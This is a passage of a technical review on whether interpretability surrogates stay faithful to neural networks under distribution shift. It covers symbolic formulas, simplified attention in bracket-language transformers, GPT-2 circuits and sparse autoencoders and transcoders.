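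To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the procedure, which produced a formula of the same form. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the removed halos, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The two models' predictions must therefore differ by at least 0.053 on average on the removed halos. This may or may not be more than on the training data, where the published errors are consistent with an average difference anywhere from 0.018 to 0.145.

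This test favours the formula in a way that a change in inputs alone might not. Cranmer and colleagues chose which halos to remove by their overdensity, the value being predicted, rather than by the inputs. Suppose two halos have nearly identical surroundings but overdensities of 0.9 and 1.1. Only the lower one is in the training data, so a network that fits that data closely will learn to predict too low a value for the other. The formula was fitted using the same data but is less flexible, so it may have picked up less of this bias.

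The formula also imitates the network only in part, because its form came from the network but its constants came from refitting to the simulation data. Refitting is sensible if the goal is a law of dark matter, but it can move the formula away from the network even within the training range, which is a problem if the goal is to learn what the network does.

### What the better prediction is evidence for

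These results may mean that the simple model has recovered the rule behind the data, which the network only approximated. The best support comes from Cranmer and colleagues' experiments with simulated particles, where they knew the true forces. They recovered several force laws from the networks, including an inverse-square law in three dimensions. Finding the same dark matter formula without the densest fifth of the halos is also encouraging, but it shows that the procedure is stable, not that the formula is correct.

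Better extrapolation alone is weak evidence for this interpretation. Eshbaugh's straight line beat the network in rich areas with an error of $84,100, but that is little reason to think house values follow a linear law. Arzani and colleagues used the same artery simulations for two tasks, with the same shift to faster flow. Their surrogate had about a quarter of the network's error on wall stress but nearly twice the network's error on the map of flow speed. They also cite a comparison in which simple linear regressions beat opaque models on about 40% of scientific extrapolation tasks, which is often enough that a single win is weak evidence that a model has the right form.

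Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, raise a more general objection. A reliable network matches the outcomes of a phenomenon, and a faithful explanation matches the network, but neither match shows that the network works as the phenomenon does. They conclude that such explanations can supply hypotheses, which need outside evidence. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defended post-hoc explanations as a source of scientific insight, provided that researchers test the results empirically. A physicist can treat the dark matter formula as a hypothesis and test it on new simulations or observations, and its fidelity to the network doesn't matter for that test.

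A surrogate's success on new data is not by itself evidence of how the network computes, since models that Arzani and colleagues fitted without any network did at least as well. Evidence about the network has to come from comparing its outputs with the surrogate's or from examining its internals. Cranmer and colleagues examined internals in their particle experiments by testing how well the true forces explained the network's messages. R² was at least 0.947 in all eight systems they listed when they limited the messages to two or three components, matching the dimensions of the simulated space, but at most 0.036 when they allowed 100 components with no penalty. A force law can therefore describe the messages of one network but have almost no linear relation to those of another trained on the same particles.

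An auditor who has to predict a deployed network's outputs therefore needs a faithful surrogate, even if a less faithful one predicts the true outcomes more accurately. Arzani and colleagues propose using the network for predictions inside its training range and the surrogate outside it. Anyone reading the surrogate would then be reading the model in use on unfamiliar inputs, so its disagreement with the network there would not mislead them. This requires detecting when an input has left the training range, which Arzani and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult.

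## Experiments on small transformers with controlled shifts

Two hospitals, states or counties differ in many ways, so a drop in fidelity between them rarely has one identifiable cause. With an artificial language, researchers can choose the difference. They write the rule that generates the inputs, keep one kind of input out of the training data, and compare the network with a simplified copy on that kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Some of their simplified copies made almost the same predictions as the network on familiar sentences but often differed from it on unfamiliar ones.

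### A language of nested brackets

A Dyck language contains every properly balanced string of brackets, such as "([]{})", and excludes strings like "([)]". Dyck-(20,10) has 20 types of bracket and allows at most ten to be open at once. The number of brackets open at a given point is the nesting depth. In the unfinished string

( [ ] {

the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2. The next closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, which is "{". One way to find it is to look for the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth of 2. The "[" also has a depth of 2 but comes earlier, so the method needs both depth and order.

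Friedman and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 sentences from this language and tested them on four sets of 20,000. Two sentences have the same structure if they differ only in their bracket types, as "()[]" and "{}()" do. One test set uses structures from the training data with new bracket types. Two others use new structures, one with sentences of up to 32 symbols and the other with longer sentences. The last set contains sentences nested more deeply than any in training, up to a depth of 20.

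The source network has two layers, each with one attention head, and represents each position with 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues tested it on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Its accuracy was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% on sentences nested more than ten deep, where guessing among the 20 closing brackets would give 5%. The network's method therefore partly works beyond a depth of ten, and a faithful surrogate would have to reproduce both its successes and its failures there.

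### Three ways to simplify an attention head

An attention head decides which earlier positions to take information from. It computes a query vector q and a key vector k for every position, and gives position j the following weight when processing position i:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

In the trained networks, the first head appears to compute the nesting depth, and the second attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways and ran the rest of the network unchanged. Each simplification produces a replacement model that can process any sentence.

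Two of the simplifications depend on data, namely the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences. In the first, singular value decomposition finds the directions that capture most of the variation in these vectors. The replacement model keeps only the first few directions, which form the columns of a matrix V, and computes each score as

$$(V^\top q_i) \cdot (V^\top k_j)$$

The vectors have few enough dimensions to plot. In Friedman and colleagues' plots, a vector's direction mostly reflects depth, and its length grows with position. A key scores highest when it is long and points the same way as the query, so the head favours the latest bracket at the right depth.

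The second simplification clusters the keys and queries separately and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. With 16 clusters of each, a table of 256 scores describes everything the head can do. But all keys in a cluster get the same score from a given query, so the head can score a later bracket above an earlier one only if the clusters happen to separate early positions from late ones.

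The third, one-hot attention, gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. It needs no fitting data, and it suits this task because the trained head already puts nearly all its weight on one bracket.

### Where the simplified networks diverge

| Test sentences | Source network's accuracy | Four-dimensional projection | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Same prediction nearly 100% of the time | Faithful |
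| New structures | Nearly perfect | Often a different prediction | Faithful |
| Greater depth | About 75% | Often a different prediction | Less faithful, slightly more accurate than the network |

Clustering follows the same pattern as projection. An analyst who tested only familiar structures would conclude that four of the 32 dimensions explain the head.

But familiar structures are not typical of the training distribution. Ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 structures, and twenty pairs can form more than six billion if depth is unlimited, so a newly drawn sentence almost never repeats a training structure unless it is short. No sentence in the familiar set is longer than 30 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sentences from the training distribution, the results were almost identical to those for long new structures. The four-dimensional surrogate was therefore less faithful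 on P itself than its near-perfect score suggested, because that score came from an easy, unrepresentative part of P. The comparison between familiar and new structures is better evidence about poorly chosen test sets than about distribution shift.

One-hot attention provides a cleaner example of a fidelity gap. It matched the network on long new structures, and therefore on typical sentences from P, but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper ones, especially at the greatest depths and where the network gave its highest weight to the correct bracket. This is probably because ordinary attention spreads more of its weight over other positions in deep sentences. Suppose the correct key competes with 50 others. If it scores 6 points higher than each of them, it gets 89% of the weight, but if it scores only 3 points higher, it gets 29%. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases.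 Using the one-hot version to predict the network's errors on deep nesting would therefore give too low an estimate, while using the projected or clustered versions would give too high an estimate.

Friedman and colleagues also examined which brackets the heads attended to when the models made errors. At depths seen in training, both the network and an eight-dimensional projection tended to attend to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. The plots suggest that this happens because one of the strongest features in the keys and queries is parity, meaning whether the depth is odd or even, and brackets two levels apart have the same parity. Parity is enough to identify the depth only in sentences that never go deeper than two. In the string "( [ { } ]", for example, the next closing bracket must match "(", at depth 1, but "{", at depth 3, is also at an odd depth and comes later.

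The eight-dimensional projection explained some of the network's errors on familiar depths. The two diverged beyond depth ten, and the projection often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the network still succeeded. On short sentences with new structures, the simplified heads also tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions from the one the network attended to, and usually too early in the sentence. They had kept parity, a coarse feature, but lost some of the information about exact depth.

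### Computer code and short commands

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers on a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. The training data were 202,395 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. Each network had four layers with four attention heads each, and the team simplified one head at a time by projection. They measured how often the original and simplified networks predicted the same character, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Every disagreement is therefore an error by the simplified network, and the measure excludes cases where simplification corrected an error by the original.

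Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions, and the difference was statistically significant however many dimensions the projection kept (p ≤ 0.005). The test compared only three pairs of averages, one pair for each training run, so it shows that the gap was consistent across runs but gives little information about its size.

The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the network can often predict from the surrounding text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function. One head mattered far more than the others for repeated names. When Friedman and colleagues reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unseen languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and attends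 to what came next. For example, if a function already contains the name "total" and the network has just read "tot", the head attends to the "a" in the earlier "total". The discarded dimensions evidently helped with this copying, more so in the other languages than in Java.

Deeper nesting produced no discernible overall gap in Java, unlike in the bracket language. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in human-written code, other parts of the text help indicate which bracket comes next, so the network depends less on precise attention. Their additional results support this. Agreement on closing brackets alone was lower in deeper functions, and the gap grew somewhat when they removed those other clues by assigning bracket types at random and adding more types.

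Another case without a gap came from SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. The network had seen the verb "jump" only on its own and then had to combine it with other words, which it did with about 99% accuracy. The simplified versions matched the network as well on these commands as on familiar ones. Earlier research had found that networks that succeed at this task represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so a projection or set of clusters fitted to those verbs would also suit "jump". A small but consistent gap appeared when the shift was to longer commands, on which the network was only about 60% accurate.

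### Too little data or weak features

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations, which roughly match the earlier distinction between missing information and limited capacity. The first is that the data used for the simplification did not include the relevant inputs. The 1,000 training sentences contain no depths above ten, so if the network encodes greater depths along other directions, a decomposition of those sentences may not preserve those directions. Plots of deeper sentences somewhat support this explanation. The greater depths appear roughly where one would expect, but closer together than the familiar depths, perhaps because the directions that separate them are missing.

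Friedman and colleagues compare this to research on the retina, where scientists long used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with bars and grids could not have revealed what they do.

But missing data cannot be the main explanation for the errors on new structures, because nearly all the sentences used to fit the simplifications were typical of P, and fidelity was still low on other sentences typical of P. The second explanation, that a feature can matter to the network's output while accounting for little of the variation in its internal vectors, fits these errors better.

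In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network output both perfectly on held-out data, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the difference without removing it, and features that were more common in the training data also tended to explain more variance.

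A weak feature creates a fidelity gap only if it also matters more often under Q than under P, just as errors on one group of patients lower fidelity more at a hospital where that group is more common. In that network, half of the answers depend on the hard feature, so a projection that dropped it would fail on familiar inputs too.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If data are missing, refitting the projection on data that includes deeper sentences should help without adding dimensions. If the feature is weak, the analyst would have to keep more dimensions, or choose them by their effect on the output instead of by variance. Friedman and colleagues expected broader data to help in some cases, but they did not report refitting the simplifications on deeper sentences.

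The experiments also don't show the effect of simplifying a whole network. When only one head is simplified, the others can sometimes compensate, while errors from several simplified heads might add up or cancel out. The networks had at most 24 heads, far fewer than a large language model. A large language model's training text is also so varied that researchers can seldom be sure a kind of input is new to it, whereas they can be sure with nesting depth in these small networks.

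### Predicting a network's rule from its attention

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal of the bracket experiments. In the closest follow-up, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a simpler bracket language and were more optimistic about what an analyst can learn from familiar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of one bracket type. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify all of them correctly by checking the nesting or merely by counting. The shifted test used strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

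All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on the shifted ones. Some checked nesting and others counted brackets. A small group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, even though they did not use this rule on familiar strings. Networks with the same design could follow different rules because of their random seeds.

Counting is also a readable surrogate, and it would match each of these networks on at least 99% of familiar strings. On the shifted strings, it always outputs "yes", while a network that checks nesting perfectly always outputs "no", so the surrogate's fidelity to that network would fall to zero. This is the extreme case from the earlier argument about missing information, and here it arises in trained networks.

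Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a network used from its attention, though not from its outputs on familiar strings. They looked for heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head on familiar strings usually checked nesting on the shifted ones. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. An analyst who can examine the source network's internals may therefore be able to predict behaviour that fidelity under P does not determine. However, the method requires many comparable networks, with some following each rule, and that is rarely possible for a large model.

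Identifying the rule was also easier than identifying how a network carried it out. Li and colleagues replaced all the attention in each network with equal attention to every earlier position, in effect another data-independent simplification. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so the simplified and original networks must have agreed on roughly 97% of them or more. On the shifted strings, the same change had large effects, lowering accuracy in networks with one kind of nesting-related head and raising it in networks with another kind. Across networks, the effects on familiar and shifted strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A quarter of the heads of the more common kind also began attending consistently to the positions where nesting had failed, which they had not done on all familiar strings.

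Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Position* that an explanation checked only on the distribution that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. They recommend tests on shifted data that keep the proposed mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. For example, a string like "())(" separates nesting from counting because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

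### Circuits on new prompts

Other researchers have run comparable tests on circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that serves as a surrogate for the whole network on some task. Researchers keep the circuit and disable the rest, usually by replacing the other components' activations with averages or with activations from a different prompt. The circuit's fidelity is typically the margin by which it scores the right answer above a wrong one, divided by the full network's margin. The ideal is therefore 1, and a value above 1 means that the circuit's margin is larger than the network's.

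One of the best-known circuits comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its discoverers described it as a simple procedure that finds the names, removes any that appear twice, and returns the one left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences that repeated Mary's name too, so the procedure should fail. The table shows how much higher the log probability of "Mary" was than that of "John" for the network and the circuit.

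| Prompt | Network | Circuit | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary mentioned once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The network's confidence in the answer fell steadily as the mentions of Mary increased. The circuit's preference dipped with two mentions but returned to about its original strength with three. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to connections that researchers had left out when they extracted the circuit. These connections would detect a repetition of Mary's name, but they had little effect in the original prompts, where only John's name was repeated. Without them, the circuit can't detect that Mary's name is repeated and always suppresses John's. The verbal description predicts failure, the circuit predicts near-perfect success, and the network falls in between,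 still preferring Mary about 89% of the time when her name appears twice.

Nainani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. When they searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original components again, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections. This is encouraging for a researcher who wants to know which parts of the network perform the task. It doesn't help someone who uses the original circuit to predict the network's confidence, because the few connections it lacks matter a great deal on the new prompts.

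Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a broader test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, covering four tasks and three language models, two of them with seven to eight billion parameters. They wrote several variants of each task that changed its wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

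| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Its circuits transferred less well as the position of the requested object changed. In one model, a circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. On the sequence task, every transfer succeeded in every model.

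Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a network can process variants of one task through different mechanisms. If so, the fidelity gap partly reflects a change in what the network does, which a surrogate fitted to one variant could not have captured. Another experiment shows that finding a circuit from more varied data can help. In one of the larger models, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit with the same number of connections, found from an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task.

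This fits the missing-data explanation, but the mixed circuit is harder to interpret correctly. About 28% of its connections appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the box circuit. A reader who saw only the high scores might mistake it for one shared mechanism.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on particular examples. They delete examples at random from the dataset, use the rest to find a circuit, and repeat this many times. They keep a component if nearly all the resulting circuits include it. On shifted image sets, these circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones at recognising what the images show, but this doesn't establish that they make the same mistakes as the network.

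The method also guarantees that its decisions about components would not change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of circuits that must agree on a component. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers five changed examples. Moving to a new kind of prompt or image changes every example, so any improvement there is an experimental finding outside the guarantee.

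## Replacement models in language models on unfamiliar text

The circuits in those experiments consist of a network's own components, many of which are hard to interpret individually. A replacement model swaps some of them for sparse modules whose pieces researchers can label. Researchers fit the modules to the network's activations on a large body of text, and may then use them to explain its behaviour on other kinds of text. Agreement between the replacement model and the network varies widely across sets of prompts, but it is less clear that unfamiliar text generally lowers it. The most direct study of the question uses theory to predict a decline, but its own results on familiar text mostly don't support this prediction.

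### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

At each position in a text, each layer of a language model produces an activation vector, a list of numbers that later layers read. GPT-2 Small uses 768 numbers, and any one of them may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector h as a sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list, called a dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

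Each column of D is one feature's direction, and each entry of z is the strength of one feature. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is strongest. A common way to fit the module is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\,\lVert h(x) - \hat h(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1\big]$$

where P is a distribution of text. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

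A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so it can take that layer's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is then

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

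where zₖ holds the feature strengths at layer k. Something that ordinary transcoders would represent again in ten successive layers may need only one cross-layer feature, which makes the resulting explanation shorter.

All three kinds of module learn to reproduce activations, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear map. This reconstructed the layers' output less accurately than transcoders did, but changed the network's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence (which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next word). The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders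 usually learn from reconstruction alone. It still shows that some reconstruction errors affect the network's predictions much more than others.

### Local replacement models

A researcher can make a replacement model exact on one chosen prompt, x₀. She runs the source network on the prompt, records how far each transcoder's output is from the true output of its layer, and adds the difference back as a constant:

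$$\hat y_\ell(x) + \big[\,y_\ell(x_0) - \hat y_\ell(x_0)\,\big]$$

She also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the network's activations on x₀ exactly. Each feature's effect on later features becomes a simple multiplication, so she can trace how the features combine to produce the output.

The match would be exact even if every transcoder always output zero, because each error term would then be its layer's entire output. The match is therefore no evidence that the replacement model is accurate on any other prompt. For example, the line fitted earlier to x² on [0, 1] was x − 1/6. At x = 0.5 the line gives 1/3 and the network gives 1/4, so the error term is −1/12. Adding this term gives x − 1/4, which is exact at 0.5 but gives 2.75 at x = 3, where the network gives 9.

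A local replacement model uses error terms computed for one prompt, so a researcher has to run the source network again to compute new ones for each new prompt. The model is useful for studying a prompt she already has, especially if she checks how much of the output comes from features and how much from error terms. To predict what the network will do on a new prompt without running it, she would need a full replacement model, which has no corrections, so each layer's errors feed into the next.

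### Agreement depends on the prompts

The agreement of about 50% cited earlier from *Understanding AI from the Inside* is for a full replacement model built from cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic's researchers tested on varied text. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, using one transcoder per layer on four Qwen-3 networks. Their prompts all concerned a memory system in which a language model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether to add, update, delete or keep stored facts, and answers questions from the store, with 50 prompts for each of these three tasks. The replacement model's top prediction matched the network's on 148 of the 150 prompts (98.7%) for the smallest and largest networks and on 146 (97.3%) for the two between them.

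Some of the difference between 50% and 98.7% probably comes from the prompts. The memory prompts follow three fixed templates, and in one of them the next word should be one of four commands. The next word of an arbitrary web page or piece of code is less constrained, so a small error in the activations is more likely to change the top choice. But the two tests also used different networks and transcoders, so they don't show how large the prompts' effect is.

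Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether their replacement models included error terms when they measured agreement. With all error terms included, a replacement model should match the original network exactly, except for rounding. The average KL divergences were 0.0004 to 0.0026, which is surprisingly low for a network with 28 to 40 replaced layers and no error terms. They found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest network and cite the 98.7% agreement as evidence that poor transcoders were not the reason. But if the error terms were included, agreement would have been high even with poor transcoders.

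*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it changes the prompts while keeping the network and the modules the same. Deshpande trained three pairs of sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small. In each pair, one learned only to reconstruct the activations, and the other also learned to preserve the information that a linear classifier could extract from them. On 2,048 passages of web text, the second kind altered the network's predictions slightly less, with KL divergences 1.0 to 2.6% lower. On 2,048 prompts that require choosing between two names, like the sentence about John and Mary, it was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points less accurate, and its errors in the margin between the two names were larger in all three pairs. Choosing between the modules by their average score on web text would therefore have selected the worse one for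 studying names.

Deshpande proves that two modules can have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features but preserve different information. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. One module always gets the first wrong by 0.5, and the other always gets the second wrong by 0.5, so both have a squared error of 0.25 on every input. If the later layers use only the first number to choose a name, the first module's error affects that choice and the second's doesn't. If only one passage in a thousand involved such a choice, the difference would barely show in an average over web text.

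### A distance between familiar and unfamiliar activations

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation, missing from these comparisons, for why a module should do worse on text unlike its fitting corpus. A network's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A dictionary fitted on one kind of text should concentrate on the directions that matter for that text, and different directions may matter for another kind.

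They summarise the activations under P by the matrix

$$M_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[h(x)\,h(x)^\top\big]$$

The eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues are the r directions in which the activations are largest on average. Let Π_P be the projection onto those directions, and define Π_Q in the same way for the shifted text. The dictionary has its own r main directions, the top left singular vectors of D, with projection Π_D. Lim and colleagues then measure

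$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_Q - \Pi_D \rVert_F$$

which is 0 when the two sets of directions span the same subspace and √(2r) when they are perpendicular. They call Δ the "faithfulness gap", but it is a distance between subspaces and involves no predictions, so it differs from the fidelity gap.

They prove two bounds. The first limits how far the network's own main directions can move:

$$\lVert \Pi_Q - \Pi_P \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_P}\,\lVert M_Q - M_P \rVert_F$$

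Here γ_P is the difference between the rth and (r+1)th eigenvalues of M_P. If that difference is small, a slight change in the text can replace one main direction with another.

The second bound concerns the information lost by keeping only the part of each activation that lies along r directions. Write R_Q(Π) for the average squared length of the part that a projection discards under Q. Then

$$\frac{\gamma_Q}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; R_Q(\Pi_D) - R_Q(\Pi_Q) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

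where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_Q. The middle expression is the extra loss from using the dictionary's directions instead of the best ones for the new text. It must grow as Δ grows, provided γ_Q is above zero.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with eigenvalues of 4 and 1, and r = 1. The best single direction discards 1 of a total of 5. If the shifted text rotates the eigenvectors by 30 degrees, Δ is 0.71, and the old direction now discards 1.75. With only two dimensions, both sides of the second bound equal the true extra loss of 0.75. The first bound allows Δ to be as large as 1.41, twice its actual value.

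Lim and colleagues tested the idea on a small ReLU network with 128 inputs and 256 hidden units. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to its hidden activations, then gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution while keeping its total variance fixed. Both Δ and the reconstruction error rose steadily, and the distance between Π_P and Π_Q tracked the change in M with a correlation of 0.993. The theory works well in this setting, where the shift is a rotation by design.

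### Later web text, financial filings and hallucination prompts

Lim and colleagues fitted a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder to one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, using text similar to each network's training data. They tested the modules on web text from after the networks' training, company financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to make language models state falsehoods. The table gives Δ for r = 64 (maximum 11.31), followed by the change in the network's loss when the module replaced the layer.

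| Module | Familiar text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17; 0.028 | 9.79; 0.020 | 9.97; 0.047 |
| GPT-2 sparse autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75; 0.019 | 10.98; 0.009 | 10.95; 0.041 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72; 0.028 | 10.75; 0.030 | 10.46; 0.035 |
| Pythia sparse autoencoder | 9.95; 0.025 | 10.20; 0.022 | 11.10; 0.017 | 11.03; 0.025 |

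Financial filings and hallucination prompts moved the activations away from the dictionaries' main directions, as the theory predicts. But the distance, Δ, predicted the change in loss poorly. For both sparse autoencoders, Δ was greatest on financial filings, where the loss changed least.

The changes in loss are also small. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, a rise of 0.009 to 0.047 means the probability of the actual next word falls by about 1 to 5% in a typical case. But each test replaced only one layer, so the results don't show how well a full replacement model would do.

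The link between Δ and the loss may be weak partly because the bounds describe a projection onto 64 directions, which is not what a sparse autoencoder does. The GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers, so its features can point in every direction, including ones outside its top 64. A random set of 64 directions in 768 dimensions would typically be about 10.8 from any given set. The GPT-2 sparse autoencoder still works on familiar text, where its distance is 9.76, not far below that. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction can differ from the projection, and they add a separate term for the difference when they relate their bounds to the loss.

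They also score how much a network's output depends on the 32 features with the largest effect. Let ℓ₀ be the score (logit) of the target word with all the module's features present, ℓ₋₃₂ its score without those 32 features, and ℓ_∅ its score with no features at all. The causal score is

$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{-32}}{|\ell_0 - \ell_\varnothing|}$$

A score of 1 means that removing the 32 features lowers the word's score as much as removing all the features. Scores can exceed 1 if the remaining features lower the word's score. Lim and colleagues treat higher scores as better.

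Their main results give this score only for unfamiliar text, so they can't show whether the score fell. An appendix reports it for unadapted modules on fresh samples of familiar text.

| Module | Familiar text | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia transcoder | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
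| Pythia sparse autoencoder | 1.438 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |

Of the nine results on unfamiliar text, only the GPT-2 transcoder's result on hallucination prompts is clearly lower than on familiar text. Seven are higher, and one is almost the same. For the Pythia sparse autoencoder, the change in loss was 0.0246 on familiar text and between 0.0170 and 0.0252 on unfamiliar text. Lim and colleagues conclude that explanations generally do not remain faithful under shift, but these baselines support that conclusion for only one combination of module and text.

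Neither the causal score nor the loss quite measures fidelity. The causal score compares the replacement model with versions of itself, so a module could score highly while disagreeing with the source network. The loss measures accuracy, because it depends on the probability given to the word that came next. Two models can have the same loss on a sentence and still predict different words. Counting how often the replacement model's predictions match the source network's on each kind of text would be easy with the same modules, and might show a fidelity gap that these measures don't detect.

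### Realigning the dictionary

Lim and colleagues also propose a remedy, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, which uses about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text to adjust a dictionary. It changes only the directions in D and leaves the encoder E unchanged, so the same features are active at the same strengths as before. The first step rotates the dictionary's main directions onto those of the new text, choosing the rotation that changes D least. The second step refits D by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large departures from the rotated dictionary. Both steps have exact solutions, so neither requires iterative training.

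The adjustment raised the causal score and lowered the change in loss in all twelve combinations of network, module and text. On hallucination prompts, for example, the GPT-2 transcoder's causal score rose from 0.737 to 0.963 and its change in loss fell from 0.0473 to 0.0014. One adjustment took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, excluding the search for good settings.

If the distance between subspaces had caused the low score, closing it alone should have raised the score. Lim and colleagues tested this by applying each step separately to the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts. They used 32 directions in this test, so the maximum distance is 8.

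| Version | Distance Δ | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotation and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The rotation eliminated the distance but made the score much worse, probably because it forces all 24,576 features into 32 of the 768 dimensions and discards whatever they contributed in the others. The refit alone left most of the distance but achieved half of the total improvement in the causal score. It also reduced the change in loss to 0.0058, achieving about 90% of the full method's reduction. Most of the benefit for this module's predictions therefore came from ordinary regression on new data.

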